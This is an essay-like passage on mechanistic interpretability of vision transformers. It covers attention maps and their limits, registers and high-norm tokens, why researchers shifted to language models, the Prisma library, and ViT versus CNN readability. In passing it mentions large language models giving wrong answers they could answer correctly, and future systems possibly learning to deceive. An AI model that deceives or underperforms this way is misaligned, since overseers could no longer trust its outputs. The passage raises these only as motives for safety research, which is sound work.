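To measure how well attention maps outlined objects, Caron and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping the patches with the most attention until they held 60 per cent of the total. They compared the masks from each model's best head with hand-drawn outlines from PASCAL VOC12, a standard segmentation dataset. They scored each match by Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap divided by the combined area. A small ViT with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 after DINO training, 27.3 after ordinary training with labels, and 22.0 with random weights. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7, 23.7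 and 21.8.

The DINO maps were far from perfect masks, but clearly better than the others. The attention of a supervised ViT of this size outlines objects little better than an untrained network's does, yet the model classifies 79.8 per cent of ImageNet correctly, against 77.0 per cent for a simple classifier on top of DINO's features. An untidy map is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to find the object.

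Caron and colleagues also mention that CNNs trained without labels contain information about object boundaries, but extracting it takes dedicated methods. DINO was new partly because anyone could plot this information directly. Researchers later got segmentations from CLIP too, by splitting its output into contributions from individual patches.

### What the maps leave out

A map of attention weights ignores the value vectors, which hold the content that moves between tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.01, and 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.009 and 0.5. The second token contributes over fifty times as much, but the map highlights the first. Even when the lengths are similar, the map doesn't show whether the head moved information about colour, shape or position. In 2023, Vilas and colleagues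 examined this content more directly by reading class predictions off the patch tokens.

Attention maps also leave out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of each layer's weights in ViT-Base. An MLP can completely change what a token represents without altering the attention weights in that layer, so two models could have the same attention maps while computing quite different things from the patches.

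A token can also receive high attention without being important for the final class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of heat-map methods, notes. Other patches may carry the same information, or later layers may not use it. A bright region may even count against the predicted class, since rollout, as Chefer and colleagues point out, doesn't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

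Language researchers had argued about much of this before the ViT existed. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights in several text models often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that swapping in different attention weights for one sentence doesn't show that the learned ones were meaningless, because a model learns its attention weights together with all its other weights. They added that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what an explanation is required to do.

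Abnar and Zuidema agreed that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but argued that attention can still offer "plausible and meaningful interpretations". Many attention maps qualify as explanations if they only have to make sense to a reader. Identifying what caused the model's answer is a stricter standard. Attention weights can suggest a hypothesis about the cause, but someone still has to test it by changing the input or the model. Images make the weaker standard very easy to meet, because a map that highlights the dog when the label is "dog" looks right whether or not those patches led the model to that label.

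### Bright spots in the background

DINO's tidy attention maps were an exception. Its successor, DINOv2, was stronger in most respects but worked badly with LOST, an algorithm that used DINO's features to find objects without supervision. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the problem to a small number of "high-norm" patch tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens tended to lie in plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours, and appeared in attention maps as isolated bright spots.

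In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, about 2.4 per cent of tokens were high-norm. They began to stand out around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to test what information the tokens contained. The models could identify an ordinary token's patch position 41.7 per cent of the time, but a high-norm token's only 22.8 per cent of the time. High-norm tokens held more information about the whole picture. From a single one, a model could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.1 per cent from a single ordinary token.

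They proposed that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. This undermines a basic assumption behind reading attention maps, that the token at each position still represents the patch there. So a bright spot over empty sky in the map doesn't mean that the sky affected the model's answer.

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the high-norm patch tokens by training models with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, which they added to the input and discarded at the output. This made the attention maps smooth again. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, though the researchers used four. Object discovery with LOST didn't improve for every model. On one benchmark, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but the score for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, slipped from 38.8 to 37.1.

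The fix required training a model from scratch, which is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by finding out how the outliers arise. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, the outliers appeared right after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons seemed to drive them. To test this, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange several outliers in the shape of a heart.

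They then added one blank token to the input and moved the outliers there. DINOv2's attention maps became about as clean as those of a version trained with registers, and its segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. Switching the neurons off instead cut OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the model needs these outliers somewhere. This is good causal evidence that the spots originate in the MLPs, which attention maps leave out. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to an existing model and retrains only a small part of it, without labels.

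Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the original experiments on more models and confirmed many of the results. But bright spots in attention maps didn't always coincide with high-norm tokens. One version of DINOv2 had bright spots at tokens of ordinary norm. Model size also mattered less than the DINOv2 results had suggested, since a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many outliers as a much larger one. They regard the underlying cause as unknown. This is compatible with the work of Jiang and colleagues, who identified the neurons that produce outliers in a trained model but didn't explain why training creates those neurons.

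The spots may also have more than one function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing to contribute, so it can put nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Alternatively, the favoured token can have a value vector of normal length, which looks the same on an attention map but gives every token attending to it much the same update.

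In the largest DINOv2, Fesser and colleagues found near-zero value vectors mostly in the early and middle layers, and shared updates mostly in the deeper ones. Interventions supported the distinction. Setting the near-zero value vectors to exactly zero made little difference, whereas removing the shared updates changed the model's final patch tokens. Registers took over most of the attention but served both purposes in turn. The maps look cleaner with registers largely because the same computation happens in tokens that the maps don't display.

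Registers have nevertheless become a standard remedy. The developers of DINOv3, the next model in the series, adopted them after comparing them with alternatives from language-model research, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026).

### Did convincing pictures reduce the demand for mechanistic work?

Attention maps were very easy to make and often looked right, which may have made researchers less curious about how the models worked. The evidence for this is indirect.

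In their paper on the Prisma toolkit, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that earlier work on vision models mostly relied on techniques such as feature visualisation and attention analysis. That fits the conjecture, but they attribute the lag partly to a lack of tools and ready-trained weights, and don't suggest that researchers were satisfied with pictures. The history of registers fits a little better. DINO's attention maps were useful for finding objects, and people who used them for that didn't need to know how the model produced them. Darcet and colleagues started looking inside DINO's successor when its maps went wrong.

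The main counterargument comes from language models. Abnar and Zuidema wrote in 2020 that visualising attention weights was the easiest and most popular way to interpret these models, yet mechanistic work on them flourished soon afterwards. The conjecture holds only if heat maps on photographs are more persuasive than highlighted words. They may well be, since anyone can see whether a map covers the dog in a photograph, but this is a guess about how readers respond.

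The weaker claim, that the maps influenced what researchers worked on without satisfying them, seems more likely. Chefer and colleagues criticised attention maps within two months of the ViT's publication, but they responded by proposing a better map. One of the tests they used to support it scored maps on how well they matched the object's outline.

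## Did researchers leave vision by choice?

The ViT appeared in October 2020. Two months later Chris Olah, who led the OpenAI team behind the Circuits thread, left the company. He then helped found Anthropic, where he studied language models. So the people with the most practice at reverse-engineering image models didn't abandon vision transformers, because they had barely had time to start on them.

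Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), describes the move from vision to language models as a decision. He says the early era of mechanistic interpretability (2014–2020) focused on vision models. When he, Olah and others founded Anthropic, they made interpretability central and chose to focus it on language models. In 2021 they worked out some of the basic mathematics and built the software they needed.

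Amodei wrote this four years later, as head of a company that sells language models, and he warns that his personal experience colours his account. A 2021 interview is better evidence of the motives at the time.

### Olah's reasons for moving to language

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah says he had switched to language models "very recently". Most of his reasons had more to do with the models' size than with language. He thought large models were probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future, and that companies would keep building them whatever Anthropic did. Large models also had problems that small ones lacked. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions even though they were demonstrably capable of giving the right ones. Nobody could study this problem in smaller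 models, because they could barely produce anything coherent.

He estimated that safety researchers who waited for other people's large models would always be one to three years behind, so he wanted them to work in the same team that trained the models. He also suggested, more tentatively, that progress on language models might have a higher impact than some other directions in interpretability. Early results encouraged him. His group had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits in language models and found it "quite easy".

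Olah was not complaining about vision, and he was still excited by the neurons in CLIP, which his team had described in a study published in March 2021. Some of those neurons were far more abstract than any the team had seen in earlier vision models. He thought that anyone who looked carefully inside any kind of neural network would probably discover something new. He also does not seem to have avoided ViTs because of their architecture. Attention heads were unlike anything in a CNN, but language models have them too, and he had to extend his idea of a circuit to include them.

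Olah's argument for large models doesn't rule out image models. He gave the CLIP study as an example of safety research that depended on access to a state-of-the-art model. But the largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters, against 86 million for ViT-Base, and the behaviour that worried him was linguistic. An image classifier can't, for example, give a user a false answer to a medical question.

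Neel Nanda had similar motives. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said he found mechanistic work fun and important, because it may be hard to tell whether a future system with human-level intelligence is safe or has learned to deceive. By then he had left Anthropic, where he had worked with Olah, to do independent research and produce learning materials for newcomers. He was about to join a DeepMind team that studied the internals of language models. His career is one example of how Anthropic's choice influenced people outside the company.

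The field was small enough for a few such careers to matter. Anthropic had 17 staff at the time of the interview, and Olah called his approach "a pretty niche thing". But researchers were already studying the internals of language models before the move. Olah mentions a community that studied BERT, mostly by testing whether a model represented some linguistic property the researchers had chosen in advance.

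Funding seems to have followed a similar pattern, though the evidence is two cases rather than totals for the field. Jaan Tallinn, an investor concerned about AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The main open-source project for mechanistic work on ViTs, which began about two years later, relied on a university lab, Canadian research grants and volunteers. Cost alone should have favored vision, since vision models were much cheaper to study. Olah guessed that many academic labs had only a couple of GPUs, the processors that neural networks run on. That is enough to run a ViT-Base but far too few for the largest language models.

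### Distill stops publishing

Distill, the online journal that had published the Circuits thread, went on hiatus on 2 July 2021. The editors gave reasons other than a retreat from vision, and described a team of volunteers who were burning out (Distill, 2021). Editors had spent more than 50 hours on some of the early articles, helping with diagrams and prose. They had to mentor authors and then decide whether to reject their work. When they published their own articles, critics accused them of using the journal to promote themselves.

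The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's purpose. They had hoped that a formal venue would get interactive articles taken seriously, but concluded that open-minded institutions accepted good articles anyway and conservative ones weren't persuaded. They now recommended that authors publish on their own websites. Olah and Nick Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the announcement, which doesn't mention a change of subject from images to language.

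The timing also makes it unlikely that the hiatus caused the move. Olah had left OpenAI seven months earlier, and the Circuits thread had published its last article in April. The hiatus may still have hurt anyone who wanted to continue the vision work. Olah told 80,000 Hours that circuit-style research was concentrated around Distill and its Slack group, so newcomers lost the obvious place to publish.

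The language work soon had a new venue in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website whose first articles appeared in December 2021. The team describes it there as a successor to the Distill series and says it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. Its stated aim is narrower, to reverse-engineer transformer language models. The first batch included a long theoretical paper, exercises, videos and a description of Garcon, the company's internal software for studying large models. None of the articles listed between then and March 2024 has a title or summary about an image model.

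Anthropic returned to visual subjects, but through language models. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes its research on faces and animals drawn in ASCII characters or in SVG, a format that describes shapes in code. One feature that was active over the eyes of an ASCII face was also active for eyes in SVG code and for mentions of eyes in prose in several languages. The model received these pictures as text, so the research didn't involve an image encoder.

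### What a hooked-model library does

Missing software is the other part of the explanation. A trained network normally returns only its final output, but mechanistic experiments need the intermediate values. Researchers can access these with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation and can save or replace the value there.

Activation patching is a typical experiment. It replaces an internal activation with one from another input to test whether that activation causes the output. With two photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, it works like this:

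1. Run the model on the dog photograph and store, or "cache", its activations.
2. Run the model on the cat photograph and stop at one attention head.
3. Replace that head's output with the stored output from the dog photograph.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the prediction moves from "cat" towards "dog".

A researcher then repeats steps 2 to 4 for each remaining head, for a total of 144 runs in a ViT-Base. If only one or two heads change the answer, they are good candidates for a circuit.

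PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, has hooks, but they attach to whole modules. An attention layer is often a single module that computes all its heads together, so a researcher who wants the output of one head has to rewrite part of the model's code. Different models also use different names for equivalent parts. A hooked-model library does this rewriting once and gives every query, key, value, attention table and MLP activation a standard name, so the same experiment runs on many models with few changes.

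Nanda created TransformerLens, the best-known library of this kind, for language models. Before vision researchers had an equivalent, they could still do the experiments, as Palit and colleagues did with BLIP. But each group had to write and check its own code, and other groups couldn't easily repeat an experiment on a different model.

### Prisma

Sonia Joseph (2024) introduced such a library for vision, called Prisma, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a LessWrong post of 13 March 2024 that she wrote with Nanda. She based the library on TransformerLens, and its first version supported ordinary ViTs, a small version of CLIP and a video transformer.

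One of Joseph's demonstrations resembled the experiment above. In a picture of a cat and a Border Collie, she found a head in a late layer that moved information about the cat's face and ears to the CLS token. Patching this one head's contribution to the CLS token changed the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie". The demonstration used a single picture, and she listed as open problems whether the head did the same in other pictures and what the rest of the circuit was.

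The release also included nine toy ViTs with one to four layers, some without MLPs. Such small models had already proved useful in language-model research. Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues had first found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. The researchers then found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Nobody knew whether vision models had an equivalent, and the toy ViTs gave researchers an easy place to look for one.

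By 2025 Prisma had grown much larger, and Joseph and colleagues describe it as giving access to more than 75 vision and video models and more than 80 trained SAEs. These SAEs saved other groups a lot of work, because training one means running a model over a very large number of images, then testing different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

Even with a shared library, a researcher who wants to patch an activation has to choose a second input that differs from the first in the right way. William Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the neglect of models that combine images and text to the lack of good methods for corrupting images. If he is right, researchers needed a technique that nobody had yet invented, and more programmers alone would not have been enough.

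### Two groups with different habits

Joseph had an unusual view of the researchers involved. She spent the summer of 2024 studying SAEs on vision models with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, then joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as a visiting researcher on video generation. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* (Joseph, 2024) is written for both communities.

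Joseph reports that most people at FAIR were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability, although a few followed it closely. FAIR had its own interpretability research and was known for its expertise in images and video and its dislike of research on large language models. SAE research, by contrast, had mostly developed on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Joseph warned LessWrong readers that her explanation of circuits might be redundant, since she had originally written it for people around FAIR.

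Each group also had methods that the other seldom used. Joseph saw growing popularity for a technique that uses CLIP's text encoder to label the parts of its image encoder. She noted that it wasn't prominent in mechanistic work on language models and suggested trying it there.

This is one person's impression of one laboratory, and she had a stake in the matter. She acknowledges that she was sceptical of giving language models priority, as was FAIR. Still, it matters that mechanistic methods were little known at FAIR, because its researchers had helped to create DINO and DINOv2, two of the ViT families that interpretability researchers most often study.

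### The argument over whether vision deserved priority

The Prisma announcement started a debate in its comments. Joseph had called it "crucial" to develop mechanistic interpretability beyond language, because future AI systems would also handle images and other kinds of data. One commenter thought that studying several kinds of model was a reasonable hedge, but found the argument odd because, in their view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful for any kind of model. They compared it to saying that fusion power research can't only look at building plants in the United States. Other countries will eventually need plants, but first somebody has to show that fusion power works.

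Another participant replied that the aim was to understand models, and that better understanding how they make decisions would help make them safe. The first commenter objected that a method that will one day detect dangerous behaviour should already be able to beat existing methods at some comparable task, at least in an artificial test, and that mechanistic work almost never did.

Joseph said she mostly agreed and might present the project differently in future. But the objection isn't really a reason to prefer language. If nobody has shown that the methods are useful, researchers should work wherever they can most easily show their usefulness, and that could be vision.

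A different commenter made roughly this case with two arguments, the first being that image models are more convenient to study. An image generator can do impressive things while being far smaller than a language model of comparable ability, so there is less to explain. For some image models, researchers also know what the right output is. An autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, so its ideal output is the original picture. Nobody knows the ideal probability for each word a language model might predict next, so researchers can say that a component makes a sensible word more likely, but not whether it does so by the right amount.

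The second argument was that language may mislead researchers because it seems easy to understand. They tend to choose a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it, but a model may rely mostly on concepts that nobody has named. People notice far more structure in pictures than they have words for, so researchers studying vision models would have to learn early to deal with unnamed concepts.

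The commenter was thinking mainly of models that generate or reconstruct images. The argument from known outputs doesn't apply to a ViT that classifies photographs, since nobody knows the ideal probabilities for "tabby cat" and "Border Collie" either. The argument from size applies to most ViTs. Part of the argument about names does too, though an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels to start from.

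Joseph went further in her reply, suggesting that language might be the special case because people divide the world into convenient pieces before they write about it. DINO learned from unlabeled pictures, so its way of dividing the world might be less biased by humans but harder to understand. She called these ideas intuitions that she had yet to make precise.

The participants in this exchange disagreed about whether mechanistic work on vision models was urgent, but no one claimed it was impossible. Joseph had to defend her project to a forum where work on language models was the norm. This is some evidence that researchers' priorities were still holding back vision interpretability as late as 2024.

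### Did better tools lead to more vision work?

Work on ViTs increased after Prisma appeared, and researchers applied both SAEs and automated circuit discovery to them. We would expect this increase if missing software was the main obstacle.

But the increase had begun earlier. Vision researchers had adopted causal tracing and the logit lens in 2023, and Joseph and colleagues acknowledge interest in vision was already growing. They also mention NNsight, another library for reading and changing a model's activations, which isn't restricted to language models. SAEs were then spreading quickly through language-model research and would probably have reached vision even without a dedicated library.

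The lack of tools may also have resulted from low interest. When Joseph announced Prisma, she and a small group of contributors had been working on it for a few months. ViTs are so similar to language transformers that, in Joseph's judgement, many existing techniques carried over cleanly. A few determined people could probably have built something similar soon after TransformerLens came out. Nobody did, which suggests that few researchers wanted it badly enough. This inference is uncertain, because academics get less credit for software than for papers, and many of them may have wanted a library that none of them had a reason to build.

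Language-model research also became easier to join once it had better tools. Joseph advised people who wanted to study vision to learn mechanistic interpretability on language models first, because the courses and tutorials used them. Anyone who followed this advice would have spent their first months on language models and had reason to stay, since plenty of problems there were still unsolved.

Anthropic's decision explains much less about researchers who had always worked on vision. They far outnumbered Olah's team at its largest, they had suitable models, and they could have started mechanistic work on ViTs in 2021. Some did look inside the models, but few used the methods of the Circuits thread. If FAIR was typical, many vision researchers had never adopted those methods.

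## Are vision transformers harder to read than convolutional networks?

Researchers who stayed with vision also faced a technical problem. Feature visualisation had produced recognisable pictures for many of InceptionV1's neurons, but it worked much less well on ViTs. If ViTs are harder to interpret, that might explain the lag without reference to researchers' choices.

A ViT could be harder to interpret than a CNN because it computes something different, or because it computes much the same thing but stores the results in a form that is difficult to read. Different experiments bear on each possibility.

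### Comparing whole layers

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared four ViTs with two ResNets, which are CNNs where each block of layers adds its output to its input. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two layers are. Suppose X contains one layer's activations for m images, with one row per image, and Y contains another layer's activations for the same images. The tables

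K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

record how similar each pair of images is according to each layer. After centring both tables, CKA compares them:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here HSIC is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two centred tables, divided by (m − 1)². CKA is high when the same pairs of images are similar in both layers, even if one layer has many more neurons than the other.

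Rotating a layer's activations by a matrix Q leaves CKA unchanged, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. This lets CKA compare networks whose neurons don't match up one to one, but it also means that CKA can't show whether individual neurons are meaningful. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, far fewer concepts had a detector, yet the CKA between the original layer and the rotated one would be exactly 1.

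The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, and early layers had little in common with late ones. The ViTs' layers were much more alike from bottom to top. Roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT resembled the lower half of a ResNet, and the next third resembled the upper half. The last third of the ViT was less similar to any part of the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on the CLS token.

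Raghu and colleagues traced these differences to attention and to the residual stream. For each attention head, they measured the average distance between a patch and the patches it attended to. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads attended across the whole image. In the first layer, the more locally a head attended, the more its features resembled a ResNet's early ones. The largest ViTs did not learn to attend locally when trained only on ImageNet, and they also performed much worse.

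The researchers then compared the size of the vector that passes a layer unchanged with that of the update the layer adds to it. This ratio was higher in the ViT than in the ResNet throughout, so each ViT layer changed the vector relatively little. To test whether this explained why the ViT's layers were so uniform, they trained ViTs without residual connections in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it.

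This makes circuits harder to trace in one respect. Olah's team could explain many of InceptionV1's features through the weights from the layer just below. In a ViT, a layer can use anything earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the features it depends on may be many layers back. But a feature that persists through several layers may need to be identified only once. The CKA results show that ViTs organise their processing differently from CNNs, but not which is easier to understand.

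### Which parts of a ViT give readable pictures?

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) write in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that nobody had directly visualised a ViT's features before, although the architecture was two years old. They adapted the method used on CNNs by choosing one coordinate, say number 50, in the vectors a layer computes for the patches, and adjusting an image to raise the sum of that coordinate over all patches. Besides the usual smoothing and small shifts, they varied the image's colours and added random noise at each step.

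Ghiasi and colleagues' visualisations were readable for the hidden units of the MLPs, but those for the queries, keys and values in the attention heads were mostly fine-grained noise, and looked much the same in early and late layers. One MLP unit in layer 5 produced an image that looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit was active on the patches with pebbles but not on the lizard. They repeated the visualisations on 38 models, including several variants of the ViT.

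The readable images also showed the same progression from edges and textures to objects as in CNNs. Most layers preserved the positions of things in the picture, and only the last layer mixed the patches thoroughly. When the researchers applied the model's classifier to a single patch token after that layer, instead of to the CLS token, it still got 76 per cent of ImageNet right on average, against 84 per cent with the CLS token. They compared the layer to the averaging step at the end of a CNN.

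Training with captions changed what the neurons responded to. In ViTs trained only on images, Ghiasi and colleagues found features for physical objects and shapes. In CLIP's ViT, they also found neurons for more abstract categories, including one for death and one for music that responded to a wide range of scenes. Others seemed to correspond to adjectives or prepositions. These selected examples don't show how common such neurons are, but they suggest that what a neuron responds to depends on the model's training as well as its architecture.

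Ghiasi and colleagues attributed the difference between the readable and unreadable parts to their width. In ViT-Base, the hidden layer of an MLP is four times as wide as the query, key or value vectors. They suggested that the model encodes many concepts in each coordinate of the narrower vectors but can separate them in the wider MLP layer.

### Why some coordinates are arbitrary

The MLP's hidden units also differ from queries, keys and values in that they come straight after a nonlinearity. The residual stream, which has no nonlinearity of its own, shows why this matters.

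Let r be the residual vector for one token. A layer reads it by multiplying it by a matrix W_in, does some computation, and writes the result back through another matrix, W_out. Now choose any rotation Q. Replace r with Qr, every W_in with W_inQᵀ, and every W_out with QW_out, and rotate the initial embedding in the same way. Each layer then receives

(W_inQᵀ)(Qr) = W_in r

which is exactly what it received before. The update it writes back is the old update, rotated. If the classifier's matrix is changed like the other reading matrices, every prediction stays the same, although each of the 768 coordinates now contains a mixture of the old ones.

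So the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. The model might represent "floppy ear" as a clean direction spread over hundreds of coordinates. Someone who studied only coordinate 50 would then see a small part of "floppy ear" along with small parts of many other features, and conclude that the coordinate was polysemantic.

A nonlinearity rules out this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. If a layer has two neurons with values (3, −1), ReLU turns them into (3, 0). Rotating the vector by 90 degrees first gives (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on the choice of axes. ViTs use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, and the same argument applies.

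Like the residual stream, queries and keys have no preferred axes, because an attention head uses only their dot products, and rotating both by the same matrix leaves those unchanged. The value vectors can rotate too, as long as the matrix that follows them compensates. So feature visualisation failed in the parts of the ViT that lack preferred axes and worked in the part that has them. Width may still explain the difference, but Ghiasi and colleagues' comparison changed the width and the nonlinearity together, so it can't separate their effects.

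Superposition and arbitrary axes are easy to confuse because both predict coordinates that respond to unrelated things. With superposition, this happens because features outnumber coordinates. Arbitrary axes can cause it even when there are only ten features in a space of 768 dimensions. A researcher could then separate all ten by finding the right rotation, whereas no rotation would fully separate features in superposition.

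The rotation argument isn't exact for a real ViT. The normalising step before each attention layer and MLP subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so training may favour some axes even though the finished network doesn't need them. These effects are reason to expect an occasional meaningful coordinate in the residual stream, but little reason to expect that most coordinates are meaningful.

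Residual connections alone don't remove the preferred axes. A standard ResNet also keeps a running sum, but it applies ReLU to that sum after each block, so the coordinates remain preferred axes. A ViT also has many neurons that are reasonable to study individually, the hidden units of its MLPs. For example, Jiang and colleagues traced high-norm tokens to a handful of these units.

### Can people predict what excites a unit?

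Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand single units. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, belonged with the strongly activating images. The researchers used the share of correct answers as the unit's interpretability score, so guessing would score 50% on average.

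They tested nine models, of which seven are CNNs:

- GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) was the oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters.
- ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 differ in width and depth.
- ConvNeXt-B is a recent CNN and the largest model in the study, with 89 million parameters.
- A "robust" ResNet-50 had learned to resist small changes to an image designed to fool it.
- A CLIP version of ResNet-50 had trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million.
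- ViT-B and a CLIP version of ViT-B were the two transformers.

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected over 130,000 responses and kept 76,000 after excluding people who failed attention checks or took part twice.

When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Scores did not rise with model size, training set size or ImageNet accuracy. ViT and ConvNeXt scored lower than GoogLeNet, but most differences between models weren't statistically significant. When planning the study, Zimmermann and colleagues had set ten percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and they found none that they considered practically relevant. With 84 units per model, the study could have missed a smaller difference.

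ConvNeXt has no attention heads, so if both it and the ViT are slightly harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, attention can't be the whole reason. Some other difference between newer and older image models may be responsible.

But Zimmermann and colleagues followed Ghiasi and colleagues in taking all their ViT units from MLPs. They assumed that single units represent features, which is more plausible in MLPs than in the residual stream. Their results therefore suggest that a ViT's most readable units are about as easy to interpret as a CNN's, but don't show that the ViT as a whole is.

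The score of 80 per cent also makes the units seem better understood than they are. When the researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, scores dropped sharply. Even in a CNN, knowing which images activate a unit most doesn't reliably predict how it responds to others.

### Are the pictures themselves reliable?

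Participants who saw synthetic feature visualisations instead of photographs did worse on every model tested. They did better with visualisations from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from any other model except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still far more helpful for the robust ResNet-50. When the test images were less extreme, participants using feature visualisations did barely better than chance.

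Zimmermann and colleagues left ViTs out of this part of the experiment because they distrusted the available method for generating synthetic images. They argued that Ghiasi and colleagues added such strong noise at each step that the method was in effect searching at random for an image that activated the unit. When Zimmermann and colleagues reduced or removed the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. The photographs still support the interpretation of the gravel unit, but this problem makes the synthetic pictures weaker evidence on their own.

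*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos et al., 2023) warned that feature visualisations can mislead. An optimised image is unlike any photograph, so whatever makes a unit respond to it may play no part in how the unit responds to ordinary pictures. This problem affects CNNs as much as ViTs. Some of the apparent difference between the two may be due to tuning, because researchers had spent years adjusting feature visualisation to work on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings chosen for GoogLeNet didn't carry over well to other models, including other CNNs.

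### Where the claim about polysemantic neurons comes from

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) states in its introduction that ViTs are more "polysemantic" than CNNs, and cites three papers. Two are theoretical papers from Anthropic, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The first analyses language transformers and the second mainly very small artificial networks, so neither compares a ViT with a CNN. The only other paper cited for the claim is *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025).

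SemanticLens collects the images that activate a unit most and uses another model, in this case DINOv2, to turn each image into a vector. If the vectors all point in similar directions, the unit gets a high score for clarity. To measure polysemanticity, the method sorts the images into two groups and adds up the vectors in each group to get v₁ and v₂. The score is then

1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. A unit that responds to both cats and cars should get a high score, because the groups would point in different directions.

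Dreyer and colleagues applied these measures to the second-to-last layer of many CNNs and three ViTs. They report clearer units in ResNets than in ViTs and attribute this to ReLU, which ResNets apply in that layer and ViTs don't. They argue that a model without ReLU can mix several signals in each unit, which leads to high polysemanticity.

However, this comparison uses different kinds of unit for the two models, and the ViT's MLP units would have been a fairer match for the ResNet's units, which come after a ReLU and so have preferred axes. The ViT units it used seem to be coordinates of the final residual stream, which are the least promising place to look for single features. They can be negative as well as positive, so Dreyer and colleagues had to count each one twice, once for the images that raise it most and once for those that lower it most.

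Width also complicates the comparison. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that narrow CNNs such as ResNet-18 are more polysemantic because they have too few units for all their features. The three ViTs are also narrow in the relevant layer, with at most 1,024 coordinates compared with 2,048 in ResNet-50. The researchers also prepared the images differently. For CNNs, they cropped each image to the region that had activated the unit, but their method didn't yet work on ViTs, so there they located the region from the patch tokens. If the ViT crops were less accurate, they would include more background and could make a unit look less clear than it is.

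The researchers checked their polysemanticity score against human judgement. Participants looked at 20 image patches for each unit and reported how many themes they saw, and their answers correlated well with the score. But all the units in that test came from ResNets.

Training can also change the score a good deal within one architecture. When Dreyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on part of ImageNet with a penalty that favours sparse activations, its polysemanticity fell from 91.5 to 67.0 per cent. The polysemanticity of a ResNet-50 fell only from 89.3 to 87.7 per cent.

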